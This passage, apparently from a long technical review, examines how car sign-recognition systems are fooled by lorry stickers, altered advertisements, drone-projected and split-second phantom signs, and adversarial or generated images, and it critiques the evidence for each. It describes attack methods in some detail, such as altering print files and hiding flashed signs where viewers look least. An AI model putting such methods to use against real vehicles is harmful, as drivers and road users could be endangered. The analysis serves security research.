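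The team compared two rules for linking a sign to a lane. The simpler one counts a sign as relevant if it is within 5 metres of the nearest lane. The stricter one also requires it to lie inside an area that the software draws around the lanes:

| Rule | Relevant signs found (%) | Signs marked relevant that really were (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 metres of a lane | 89 | 54 |
| Within 5 metres and inside the area | 89 | 64 |

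The stricter rule reduced false alarms without missing any more relevant signs, but 36 of every 100 signs it marked as relevant still did not apply to the car. These figures cover all kinds of signs and measure only how well signs were linked to lanes, so they are not an error rate for speed limits on a finished vehicle.

Neither rule would help much with a sticker on the lorry ahead. The lorry is in the car's own lane, inside the area, and the sticker faces the following driver. Its position and angle alone would make it seem more relevant than many genuine signs. The system could reject the sticker by detecting that it is attached to a lorry or moving with one, but the lane rules do not check for either.

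Lazar and colleagues got much better results on the narrower question of whether a sign's support is a larger sign, as when a speed-limit disc is part of an information board. They classify the disc as embedded if its box lies within the board's box, the two are close together in three dimensions, and they face nearly the same way. This test had 99% precision and 99% recall. It uses depth to distinguish a disc on a board from one that only appears in front of it. Applying the test to an advertisement would require the detector to find the advertisement first, which a detector trained only on signs is unlikely to do.

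### Misreadings on ordinary roads

Drivers and testers have reported several cases of production cars accepting false signs that nobody had designed as attacks. In the best-known case, which Nassi and colleagues cite from a 2020 press report, a Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt. Another Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. Their reference list also includes a 2021 headline about billboards, among other things, fooling Tesla's software.

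The Burger King case is weaker evidence of insensitivity to surroundings than it seems. Restaurants often put their signs on poles beside the road, so the sign may have been mounted and placed much like a road sign. Its colours, outline or lettering could have caused the error. The moon is a clearer case because it had no pole or housing, although a traffic light at night may also appear as a coloured disc against a dark sky.

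Speed stickers on lorries better isolate the effect of surroundings. Some countries require heavy vehicles to display their own maximum speed on the back, often as a number in a red ring. Such a sticker can have the same outline, colours and digits as a genuine sign, and differ mainly in size and in what it is attached to.

In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) tested how well production cars follow British road rules. A Vauxhall Insignia and a BMW 740Li both read most speed-limit signs correctly, but occasionally mistook stickers on the back of a van or lorry for speed limits. The German news site heise online reported a similar case in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, in which a car read a symbol on a lorry trailer's tarpaulin as a speed limit.

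A map did not prevent the errors in the British test. McLachlan and colleagues concluded that the camera's reading overrode the correct limit from the map, and they thought the makers had intended this so that cars would follow temporary signs at roadworks. The BMW also repeatedly displayed 80 mph after passing the same 30 mph sign on an urban lane. This was a misread digit, but checking the reading against the map or a list of legal British limits could have caught it.

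The same BMW failed to recognise a stop sign held by a school crossing patrol. Its detector may rely on signs being mounted on posts, which would be a harmful sensitivity to context, or it may never have learned this sign, since British crossing patrols carry a round one rather than a red octagon. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the car reads stop signs in general. According to the text, the BMW correctly identified fixed ones, but according to the summary table, it failed to identify most stop signs.

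Stop signs on clothing are a common hypothetical example, but there don't seem to be any documented cases or counts of cars obeying them.

These reports show that production cars sometimes accept signs in places where no driver would obey them, but none gives a rate. Drivers remember the lorry that made their car display the wrong limit and don't notice the hundreds of lorries that had no effect. To estimate how often cars make this mistake, a tester would also have to count the stickers and posters that the cars correctly ignored.

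### Speed assistance in the European Union

These errors have become more noticeable because new cars sold in the EU have needed intelligent speed assistance (ISA) since 2024. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, ISA displays the current limit and alerts the driver when it changes, using a camera, satellite navigation, a digital map or a combination of these.

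Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested three cars with ISA on real roads and reported the results in 2026. It scored each car in two ways. The first was the share of the distance driven for which the displayed limit was correct, which IOTA, a British transport body, describes as the basis of the EU's own assessment. The second was the share of limit changes that the car displayed correctly. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* gives rounded scores for the best and worst cars:

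| Car | Correct by distance (%) | Correct at limit changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 98 | 90 |
| Worst | 91 | 74 |

The worst car got about one in four speed-limit changes wrong, although its display was correct for more than 90% of the distance. Both can be true because a car can show the right limit for many kilometres on a motorway and then make several mistakes within a few minutes in a town.

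Neither score separates errors caused by false signs, such as a sticker on a lorry, from other errors. A car can also display the wrong limit because it missed a genuine sign, misread a digit, used an outdated map or read a sign for another lane.

Both scores could also stay high despite false signs. If a car reads ten lorry stickers in 500 km and displays each false limit for 300 metres, it shows a false limit for 3 km in total, which lowers its distance-based score by only 0.6 percentage points. If the stickers appear between changes in the real limit, the score at limit changes may not fall at all. A maker therefore gains little in a distance-based assessment by eliminating brief errors.

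Autonomous Vehicle International reports that all three cars in the tests displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, with several instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. This result may be more closely related to context than the others. British car parks and industrial sites often have private signs with limits of 5 or 10 mph, so the cars may have correctly read some signs that did not apply to the road. A 100 could come from a foreign coach that displays its own maximum speed in km/h. The published accounts don't identify the causes, and misread digits or faulty map data could produce the same numbers.

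Thatcham's engineers want cars to filter out any speed limit that a country does not use. Auto Express likewise suggests changing the software to reject readings such as 100 mph in Britain. This would be easy and would remove the most obvious errors, but a car would still accept a 30 or a 50 on the back of a lorry, because those are legal limits.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety ratings, has begun paying more attention to where a speed limit applies. According to Business Motoring's *Too low a BYD in ADAS safety tests*, its tougher test of driver assistance covers lane relevance, road features and local hazards, and the BYD Atto 3, one of the cars tested, did not interpret road signs correctly. Testing lane relevance should help with limits meant for exits or parallel roads. However, unless the testers include a sticker on a lorry in the car's own lane, a car could do well on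 the test and still mistake such a sticker for a road sign.

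## Signs hidden in advertisements and projections

A driver behind a lorry recognises the speed limit on its sticker and works out that it applies only to the lorry. If a detector ignores colour as well as surroundings, it may accept not only such stickers but also numbers that a driver would never connect with a speed limit.

An attacker can hide a false sign in an advertisement when a detector ignores both colour and surroundings. The image needs only the right outline and digits, so it can match the advertisement's colours and layout, and a driver reads it as part of the advertisement. If the detector ignored only colour, the attacker would still have to put the sign where signs normally stand, and a disc with a green border on a roadside post would look odd to drivers. A sign on a bus could fool a detector that ignored only surroundings, but it would need a red border, which drivers know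 well.

The outline and digits then have to be clearer, because they provide all the evidence. In the invented detector described earlier, a miscoloured sign in normal surroundings needs outline and digits of quality q of at least 0.75. If the surroundings are wrong too, the condition becomes 6q ≥ 5, so q must be at least 0.83. A printer can easily produce a disc and digits that sharp. The attacker's choice of colours may still be limited. If the detector relies on the pattern of light and dark, as the tests on negatives suggest many networks do, it will probably need dark digits on a light background.

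### The lottery advertisement

Nassi and colleagues reasoned that if the Mobileye 630 PRO ignores colour and context, it should mistake a suitable number in an advertisement for a speed-limit sign. They chose a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers look like such signs. They changed its 35 to a 30, put the printed advertisement on the back of a car to imitate one on a bus, and followed the car around a closed car park.

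The Mobileye display showed a limit of 30 km/h in one demonstration and 50 km/h in another. The 50 was one of the original, unaltered winning numbers.

The lottery test is good evidence that the device can mistake an advertisement for a road sign. It adds little to the evidence on colour, because the team did not print the same advertisement in other colours. The earlier trials with miscoloured signs and the tree offer a plausible explanation for the mistake, but the team did not test that explanation here.

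The team also had to infer which part of the advertisement caused each reading, because the device displays only the speed limit, not where in the image it found it. The altered advertisement contained both a 30 and a 50, and the paper does not explain why the device reported a different one in each demonstration. Covering each number in turn would have helped identify the cause. An attacker who wanted to slow traffic to 30 might instead make the device report 50.

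The demonstration used one device and one advertisement, and the paper does not report how many drives were made. A car park also differs from a road in speed and traffic. However, a real bus could give the device more opportunity to make the mistake, because a car may follow the bus for minutes with the advertisement in view, whereas a roadside sign is readable for only a few seconds. If the device had an independent 1% chance of misreading the number each second, it would have a 3% chance of doing so over three seconds and a 45% chance over a minute.

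In the proposed attack, the attacker would first break into a printing house's computer and alter the advertisement before it was printed. The team did not try this. They argue that printing houses are easier targets than digital billboards, whose owners already had warning of the risk from the group's earlier work.

Nassi and colleagues call the alteration "stealthy and unobservable to humans", but they did not test this on people. A lottery player checking a ticket might well notice that the 30 was wrong. The attack only requires that drivers not see the 30 as a speed limit, which is plausible when it appears in a row of lottery results. It is less clear how a driver would react to a limit of 30 appearing on the in-car display, or whether the driver would connect it with the bus.

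### Accident and attack

The unaltered 50 shows that an ordinary advertisement can cause the error without an attacker. If a lottery draws five numbers from 1 to 50, and a device recognises only multiples of ten as speed limits, about 42% of draws would contain at least one number that the device could report as a limit. The device would probably not misread all of them, since size, typeface and viewing angle also matter.

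Carmakers warn customers about similar errors. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of an owner's manual, lists conditions that can cause trouble, including signs attached to other vehicles and numbers or pictures that the system mistakes for speed limits. It also lists misread minimum-speed signs, which under the Convention differ from maximum-speed signs mainly in colour, although Kia doesn't give the cause of the error. According to Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, the system may display nonexistent signs when a signboard or structure resembles a sign in colour or shape. Neither manual gives an error rate, and manufacturers have good reason to list even rare faults.

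An attacker can choose the number, place and time of the misreading. On a city street with a limit of 50, the accidental reading of 50 would have happened to be correct, while the altered number would have displayed a false limit of 30. An attacker could also put the advertisement on a bus that uses a particular road every day.

An investigator could identify an altered advertisement by comparing the print with the designer's original file. If a car misreads an unaltered advertisement, the investigator would instead have to show it to the same device again to establish that the advertisement caused the error.

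### Signs projected from a drone

The Ben-Gurion team used projected light before it used print. For *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues mounted a portable projector on a drone and drove the Renault Captur along a city street with a 30 km/h limit. The drone projected a speed-limit sign near the passing car, and the Mobileye display changed to 90 km/h. In their later account of the same work, they specify that the sign appeared on a building beside the road.

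This demonstration took place on a street, so it is more realistic than the trials with a white screen. It also shows that the attacker needn't leave an object at the roadside. But the papers describe only one such drive, and the device could only inform the driver, who would presumably not have tried to drive at 90 there. A map with the street's limit could have caught the error, but a filter that rejects nonexistent limits would not have, provided that 90 was a legal limit somewhere in the country.

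In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues also tried phantoms on a Tesla Model X, whose Autopilot driver-assistance system can steer and brake. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road, and the car slowed from 18 to 14 mph. Its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a person there, since there was only an image. On their project page, the researchers guess that Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the camera's detection is enough to make the car brake.

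Sunlight washes out a projected image, and projecting onto bricks or leaves distorts it. A digital billboard avoids both problems because its screen is bright and flat. People also already expect the pictures on a billboard to change.

### A stop sign in a video advertisement

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), the conference paper on this research, covers "split-second phantoms", which appear for a fraction of a second. In the best-known demonstration, the team added a stop sign to a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe playing the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. They engaged Autopilot on a Tesla at the start of the road, and the car stopped when the sign appeared for half a second in the upper left corner of the screen.

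The Tesla used HW3, the newest Autopilot hardware at the time. Unlike the Mobileye readings, this error changed how the car moved. The screen was about 93 cm wide and 52 cm high, so the sign in its corner must have been much smaller than a normal stop sign, but the car evidently did not reject it for being too small.

Unlike a roadside billboard, the television stood in the road and was itself an obstacle. The researchers attribute the stop to the sign, which Autopilot had identified. *Demo* does not describe a second drive towards the same television playing the original advertisement, which would have shown whether the screen itself caused the stop.

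The accounts of this test don't mention any change to the sign's colours, and the attack didn't require one. It depended on the car accepting a stop sign on a television and the driver not noticing the sign in time. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprinted WIRED article, the team wrote an algorithm to find the parts of a video frame least likely to attract a viewer's attention.

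### How long a phantom has to last

The published durations seem to disagree, mainly because they come from different devices and answer different questions:

| Device | Duration | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | 100 ms | The shortest projection that worked |
| Mobileye 630 PRO | 125 ms | A duration that fooled the device in later work |
| Tesla Model X | Over 416 ms | Projections that the car detected every time |
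| Tesla Model X | 500 ms | The stop sign in the video advertisement |

The two Mobileye figures are compatible, since a device that accepts a sign after 100 ms should also accept one that lasts 125 ms. Both may represent three video frames, which last 125 ms at 24 frames a second and 100 ms at 30, although the team does not say that this explains the difference.

Nassi and colleagues suggest that flashes shorter than 100 ms all failed because of the camera's frame rate. The frame rate could make short flashes unreliable, but it doesn't as easily explain why they all failed. If the camera took a picture every 100 ms, it should capture a 50 ms flash in about half of the attempts. The complete failure suggests that the software needed to detect the sign in more than one frame. However, the team reports only "a few experiments", so the short flashes may have failed by chance.

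The Tesla figure comes from a more systematic test. The researchers projected video at 24 frames a second onto a white screen 2 metres in front of the car. They made 24 videos, one for each duration from a single frame to a full second. In the first video, a stop sign appeared for one frame in every second, one frame later each time. They then measured the share of appearances that the car detected. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms (ten frames).

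If each video ran once, signs lasting more than ten frames appeared 105 times, but those lasting exactly eleven frames appeared only 14 times. Detecting all 14 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 81%. So the car very probably detects a phantom that lasts most of a second, but the evidence is weaker for those lasting just over 416 ms. The signs also appeared about a second apart. If the car's software kept information from one appearance to the next, the appearances were not fully independent, and a single flash might be detected less often.

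The project page's summary also states that a Tesla stopped for a stop sign that lasted 125 ms, which is harder to reconcile with other accounts. Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduces the page's text from that January, in which the phantoms that lasted 125 ms were one in an advertisement and another projected from a drone. In that text, the Tesla brakes for a projected person, and no duration is given. The WIRED article likewise gives an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device, and 0.42 seconds for reliable detection by the Tesla.

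The summary therefore probably combines the Tesla result with the Mobileye duration. A Tesla might occasionally stop for a sign that lasts 125 ms, since 416 ms is the duration needed for reliable detection, not the shortest that can work. But the detailed accounts of the advertisement test all give half a second, which is the safer figure to use.

The half-second duration isn't entirely certain, because *Demo* also states that the sign occupied nine consecutive frames. Nine frames last 375 ms at 24 frames a second and 300 ms at 30, and would last half a second only at 18. If the advertisement ran at a normal video speed, either the frame count or the duration is wrong. A duration of 375 ms would put the sign slightly below the range in which the Tesla detected every phantom.

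All these durations are much shorter than the few seconds a real sign stays in view. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres in 100 ms and 5.8 metres in 416 ms.

A sign flashed briefly can still affect a car after it disappears. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from brands that sell well in the United States. They found that commercial sign readers commonly use what they call spatial memorisation, storing a detected sign with its location until the car has dealt with it, for example by driving past that location. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than 3 seconds, but spatial memorisation has no fixed time limit.

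Spatial memorisation makes it easier to add a false sign than to hide a real one. Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding at each of n independent moments when the car could detect a sign. For a false sign, one success is enough, while an attack that hides a real sign has to succeed every time:

chance of adding a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

If p is 0.1 and n is 20, the false sign works 88% of the time, and the chance of hiding the real sign is almost zero. A flash gives the attacker fewer moments, so n is smaller, but the car may keep responding after the advertisement returns to normal.

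Wang and colleagues tested commercial systems only against attacks that hide signs. Of the 30 combinations they tried, 28 failed, but this doesn't show that a phantom would also fail. They don't name the four cars, so it is uncertain whether the Tesla Model X has this kind of memory. The old Mobileye device was not a factory-fitted system of the kind they tested.

### Three ways to miss a sign

People can miss a false sign because it is too brief, because they take it for something else, or because they recognise a picture of a sign and dismiss it as not real. Each requires something different from the detector:

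| Why a person misses it | Example | Must the detector accept wrong colours? | Must it accept wrong surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too brief | Half-second stop sign in a video | No | Yes |
| Taken for something else | Lottery number | Usually | Yes |
| Dismissed as not real | Stop sign pictured on a billboard | No | Yes |

A detector's disregard for colour matters most when the attacker wants to disguise a sign as something else. An attacker who flashes a stop sign, or includes one in a road-safety poster, can leave it red.

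#### Too brief

Somebody looking straight at the screen can recognise a stop sign shown for half a second, so whether a driver notices it depends mostly on where the driver is looking. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED, "The driver won't even notice at all", but *Demo* calls the image only "hard to perceive" and reports no test of whether drivers notice it.

Drivers may notice a stop sign hidden in a billboard advertisement. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), drivers have to look for most road signs deliberately, but stop signs are among the exceptions because they are conspicuous. Billboards attract more attention than any other roadside object. The risk of drivers noticing the sign may be why the team looked for the part of each frame that draws the least attention.

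#### Taken for something else

Drivers can look at the lottery number for as long as they like, so the disguise has to work even under close inspection. It probably does, because a winning number doesn't look like an instruction to drivers. Similarly, drivers can clearly see the Burger King logo that a Tesla took for a stop sign, and they know that it belongs to a restaurant. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) records that the error did no harm and that Burger King used it in a marketing campaign.

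*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) shows how researchers could test such a disguise. It studies a different attack, in which a car may mistake patches of sunlight for lane markings. People watched simulated drives with and without the attack, and failed to identify it in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. A similar share raised no alert during the videos without the attack, so viewers seem to have taken the patches for ordinary light. The simulated cars moved at only about 8 to 12 km/h, which gave people more time to look than they would have on most roads.

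Researchers could run an equivalent test of the lottery advertisement by showing people the original, the altered version and a genuine 30 sign, and asking after each drive what the speed limit was. They could then ask separately whether anything about the advertisement seemed odd. The first question would test whether people take the number for a speed limit, and the second whether they notice the alteration, which the team's claim about stealth does not distinguish.

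#### Dismissed as not real

In 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman found that a Model 3 on Autopilot kept braking in the middle of one stretch of road. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* explains that the cause was a roadside billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses. It showed a stop sign beside a police officer who would have been about 20 feet tall at that scale. Hardly any driver would have stopped for the pictured sign, even though any driver could recognise it.

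Crude imitations can also fool a detector. A Jalopnik writer once got a Mazda's sign reader to accept a misspelled sign drawn in marker pen. Someone standing next to the sign would have known it was fake, but the system recognised it despite the misspelling.

An attacker could display a sign openly, since people have little reason to report a stop sign on a safety poster. Drivers who recognise the picture are still not prepared for what the car may do. The Autopian describes a case in China in which a Li Auto L9 travelling at just under 50 mph passed under a billboard advertising vans. The car braked hard, apparently because its emergency braking system mistook the pictured vans for real ones, and another vehicle reportedly hit it from behind.

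## Images that detectors read as signs and people do not

In an appearance attack, the attacker tries to make an image that a detector reads as a chosen sign but people see as something else, such as a logo or a panda. The school-bus billboard, by contrast, openly showed a stop sign. Researchers score appearance attacks by their success rate, the share of images, video frames or drives in which the detector reports the attacker's chosen sign.

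These attacks work because people and detectors use different cues to recognise signs. Much of the difference seems to be in how heavily they rely on the word on a stop sign. In a feature-removal test by Sato and colleagues, detectors still reported 88% of one image generator's signs reading "hello" instead of "STOP" as stop signs, compared with 7% for people.

A later comparison suggests a narrower gap between detectors and people. Ma and colleagues generated pictures by the same method and compared those that contained the word STOP with those that did not. Without the word, the share of people who saw a stop sign fell from 68% to 26%, and the average success rate over eight detectors fell from 45.8% to 15.3%, a slightly larger drop in proportion. This may differ from the earlier result because "hello" still puts lettering across the panel, while some of these pictures may have had none.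 Detection could depend on something that looks like lettering, whatever word it spells.

### Altered logos and invented signs

In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) extended attacks on sign recognition from real road signs to logos and advertisements. In their own recognition system, a circle finder picked out round objects, and a neural network trained on the German sign collection classified each cut-out.

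A circle finder can detect any round logo as a possible sign. This normally does no harm, because the network gives the logo a low score and classifies it differently from frame to frame, so the system can discard it. One unaltered logo scored 0.59 as a sign for crossing bicycles. After the researchers altered it, the network classified it as a stop sign with a score of 1.0. They also made custom signs by adding a drawing or text such as "Hello, World" to blank discs, in colours chosen to make the network misclassify them.

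The team printed two examples of each kind as 30-inch posters, stuck them on a pole, and drove towards them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. The network classified the logos as the chosen sign in 56.60% of frames, and the custom signs in 95.24%. The rate was probably lower for the logos because an altered logo still has to look like the original, which leaves the attacker less freedom.

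Both figures cover only the frames in which the circle finder detected the poster, and there can't have been many. The car started about 80 feet away and the team analysed six frames a second, which gives about 33 frames per approach. The percentages would match 30 frames out of 53 for the logos and 40 out of 42 for the custom signs. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate drives. The researchers report no test of what people saw.

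An image that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. One reason, given in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), is that a classifier receives a sign already cut out and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, whereas a detector must estimate the box around the sign itself. *Rogue Signs* also relied on cut-outs.

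*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) extended the method and consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. But the researchers altered speed-limit signs, and people still saw a speed limit, so the trial doesn't show whether a logo would have worked.

### Patches optimised pixel by pixel

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, attacked complete detectors. Their software adjusted the individual pixels of a poster until YOLOv3 reported a stop sign. On a cloudy day, the 60 cm poster fooled the detector in over 80% of frames from straight ahead, up to 25 metres away. In sunshine it worked well up to 15 metres, but reflections interfered with it farther away.

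Such a poster looks like coloured noise to people. The software fits it to one network's weights, so it need not resemble a sign, but other networks may not detect it as one. Ma and colleagues tested a patch supplied by Zhao's team. It succeeded in 98.6% of images on YOLOv3, the network it was fitted to, and in 17.0% on average over eight detectors, including YOLOv3. Over the other seven, the average was about 5%.

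Zhao and colleagues had reported success rates of up to 72% outdoors on detectors they had not used to design the attack. Two of those detector types, SSD and Mask R-CNN, also appear in the later comparison, so the choice of detectors doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The 72% is a best case, and it may come from the team's other attack, which hid real signs. The tests also differed, since Zhao's team filmed printed posters while Ma's team pasted small digital pictures onto photographs.

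A patch that fails in most frames could still fool a car with spatial memorisation, which stores the signs it detects. Wang and colleagues reproduced Zhao's method, printed the resulting patches and tested them outdoors on six detectors that had not been used to design them. They estimated that a car with this kind of memory would register a false stop sign in 64.2% of approaches.

Zhao's team also noticed, when trying to hide real signs from detectors, that an altered stop sign was still likely to be recognised if it stood outdoors on a pole. A pole may therefore help a detector recognise a doubtful sign without being necessary for it to mistake a poster for a sign.

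### Pictures from written descriptions

Sato and colleagues used text-to-image generators to make pictures that looked like signs or artwork instead of noise, without having to optimise them against any detector.

Sato and colleagues printed 11 of these pictures on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together, and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign for eight of them (73%). The team had chosen the 11 for their high scores on research detectors. Wang and colleagues confirmed with the team that each print was tried only once. With so few trials, the true rate for pictures chosen this way could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The prints worked less reliably at other distances, and Sato and colleagues thought they might not pose an immediate threat to fast-moving cars.

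The study's two best-known figures are that 93% of people did not see the sign and that 73% of prints fooled a Tesla, but they come from different sets of pictures. The people saw pictures from the generator DeepFloyd IF. Many of the prints that fooled the Tesla came from other generators, including Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion 2 and Google Duet, which the survey did not cover.

The 88% detection rate comes from running detectors on the generated pictures alone. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted pictures from Sato's released collection, apparently those made with Stable Diffusion 2, into six street scenes. On YOLOv5, which both teams tested, the success rate for pictures with altered text fell from 56% to between 39% and 46% in these scenes. On the newer YOLOv10, the rate was between 23% and 33%.

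The scene affected the result, but not in the way a driver would expect. The detector gave one picture a score of 0.80 as a stop sign when it hung in the sky of one scene, but did not detect it on the front of a building in another.

Xing and colleagues then built a system in which language models rewrite the description and choose a position until the picture fools the detector. It succeeded 79–91% of the time in the six scenes. Part of that success comes from the system trying again when a picture fails.

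### DiffSign

Ma and colleagues combined the generator with feedback from a detector. In their method, DiffSign, the detector's scores steer the picture towards the chosen sign, while the description leaves out the word or number that people would recognise. They compared it with the earlier methods by pasting stop-sign attacks onto 1,000 varied backgrounds. The table gives success rates in percent, with an asterisk for the detector used in designing or selecting each attack:

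| Detector | Pixel patch (Zhao) | Sato's method, without STOP | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 98.6* | 1.8 | 92.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.5 | 8.3* | 82.2* |
| YOLOv11 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 84.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4 | 36.5 | 99.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7 | 44.4 | 100 |
| DETR | 4.3 | 11.9 | 42.0 |
| SSD | 1.8 | 6.0 | 81.8 |
| Average | 17.0 | 15.3 | 82.7 |

DiffSign worked as well on the seven other detectors as on YOLOv5, so its pictures evidently contain something that many detectors respond to. The figures for single detectors are less dependable than the average. For example, DETR labelled only 42% of the pasted pictures as signs, but it did so in 99% of frames when the team filmed a printed one outdoors.

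The outdoor tests used 60 cm posters at distances of up to 30 metres, and the average success rate was 83.3%. Posters for a 5 km/h limit worked in over 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The success rate of posters for a stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night.

The team also tested two production cars from leading brands on a sunny afternoon, using posters of a 5 km/h limit sign and a children-crossing warning. They placed the posters straight ahead or to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario, while a passenger in the back seat watched the displays. Between passes they moved the car away to clear its memory of the sign. The overall success rate was 97%, which would fit one failure in 30 or 40 passes.

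This is stronger evidence than the Tesla trial, because the cars were moving and the team repeated each scenario. One of the cars could not read stop signs, and the team did not test either car with a false stop sign, so the detailed results for stop signs come from research detectors. Ma and colleagues also report no tests with an ordinary picture of similar outline and colours. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much DiffSign added, since a Mazda once accepted a misspelled sign drawn in marker pen.

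In a driving simulator, the DiffSign stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the earlier attacks never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range. On YOLOv3, Zhao's patch worked only within about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from 30 metres away, which gave the simulated car time to react.

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the DiffSign car trials. One of the closest new papers, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), tests a defence against stickers on a real speed-limit sign, which people would still recognise.

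### What the surveys asked

To find out whether people would overlook the pictures, Ma and colleagues asked 121 participants two questions. One was whether they thought there was a real sign of the relevant type in the image. The other was whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. The answers were, in percent:

| Picture | Saw the sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90 | Not reported |
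| Pixel patch (Zhao) | 21 | 12 |
| Sato's method, without STOP | 26 | 18 |
| Sato's method, with STOP | 68 | 63 |
| DiffSign | 21 | 41 |

DiffSign and the pixel patch hid the sign equally well, with 21% of people seeing it in each, but DiffSign's pictures looked more plausible. Ma and colleagues attribute this to elements such as pandas, which make the pictures resemble everyday artwork.

Still, 59% of participants did not think the DiffSign pictures were likely to appear in daily life. The study has no comparable figure for ordinary advertisements, so it is unclear how unusual the pictures seemed. People might also call a real but unusual poster unlikely.

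The word "real" may have affected the answers here, as in the survey by Sato and colleagues. In that survey, the 93% for the "hello" pictures should be compared with the 35% of answers that were "no" for genuine signs. The 90% in Ma's survey is a much better baseline.

Xing and colleagues used a language model to score how natural their pictures looked in each scene. This is easy enough to repeat for every picture, but the scores reflect how the model rates location and size and don't show whether people see a stop sign.

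### A driver's glance

Participants in these surveys looked at still pictures and answered a direct question. Drivers have a few seconds at most, have other things to watch, and are not being asked about signs. They could therefore notice more or fewer of the pictures than participants did. They might notice fewer because a question about stop signs makes people look for one.

But drivers also see much of the roadside from the corner of the eye, where a word is hard to read and a red octagon may still be recognisable. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) reports an experiment in which people tried to tell apart images synthesised to match a network's internal features. Performance hardly changed across the visual field when the features came from an ordinary network, but for a network trained to resist adversarial changes it followed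 much the same trend as for images from a model of peripheral vision. Where an image falls in the visual field can therefore affect what people notice, and a survey in which people look straight at the picture doesn't capture this.

A driver who saw a red panel with a panda on it at the edge of their view might mistake it for a stop sign. If the driver braked, the panel would have fooled both the person and the car, as a counterfeit sign would.

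Pedestrians and road inspectors have more time to look than drivers do, so a still picture and the question about daily life are fairly realistic for them, and the 41% is probably a better guide for them than for drivers. A test like the one suggested for the lottery advertisement would be more realistic for drivers.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Sato and colleagues favour a different explanation for their results, which is that the generated pictures contain statistical patterns that detectors use and people cannot see. If they are right, a detector could detect a blue stop sign because of such a pattern, and this would be poor evidence that the detector ignores colour.

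The idea comes from work by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, whose definitions *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adapts. A feature f is a number that a network computes from an image x. Let y be +1 if the image shows a stop sign and −1 if it does not. In simplified form, with E for the average over images:

useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robust: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature is useful if its value tends to be high for stop signs and low for everything else. It is robust if this still holds after each image has been altered in the most damaging way possible within a small size limit. Features that are useful but not robust are called non-robust, and according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), they typically look like noise to people when isolated.

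Sato and colleagues tested whether hidden patterns help classifiers recognise generated pictures as stop signs. They trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on versions processed to keep mainly robust features. Both averaged 93% on generated pictures of normal stop signs. When the descriptions used to generate the pictures changed the sign's shape, colour, text and pattern, the ordinary classifier still called 78% of the pictures stop signs, and the other called 61%. The second classifier's larger drop suggests that hidden patterns helped the ordinary one.

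They don't seem to have been the main cause, though, because the classifier trained to do without them still accepted most of the pictures. The difference also comes mostly from one generator, DALL-E 2, where it was 36 percentage points. It was only 8 points for Stable Diffusion 2 and 6 for DeepFloyd IF, or four and three pictures if each set had 50. For fire hydrants from Stable Diffusion 2, the difference went slightly the other way. The test failed for horses because the classifier trained on processed photographs could not recognise horses in normal ones.

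Both classifiers also had to assign each image to one of the object types in the COCO collection, apparently with no option for "none of these", whereas a detector can report no objects. A patterned board with lettering probably looks more like a stop sign than a horse or a carrot, so a classifier might label it "stop sign" even if it contained no hidden pattern.

Another possibility is that generators and detectors learned the same quirks from the same photographs. To check, Sato and colleagues split three collections of small pictures in half and trained generators and classifiers on the same half or on different halves. Accuracy was about the same either way. The largest gap was 7 points, on one half of CIFAR-10. That makes memorised photographs an unlikely cause. But two halves of one collection share general traits, such as how the objects are framed, so a generator and a detector could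 still have learned the same traits from different halves.

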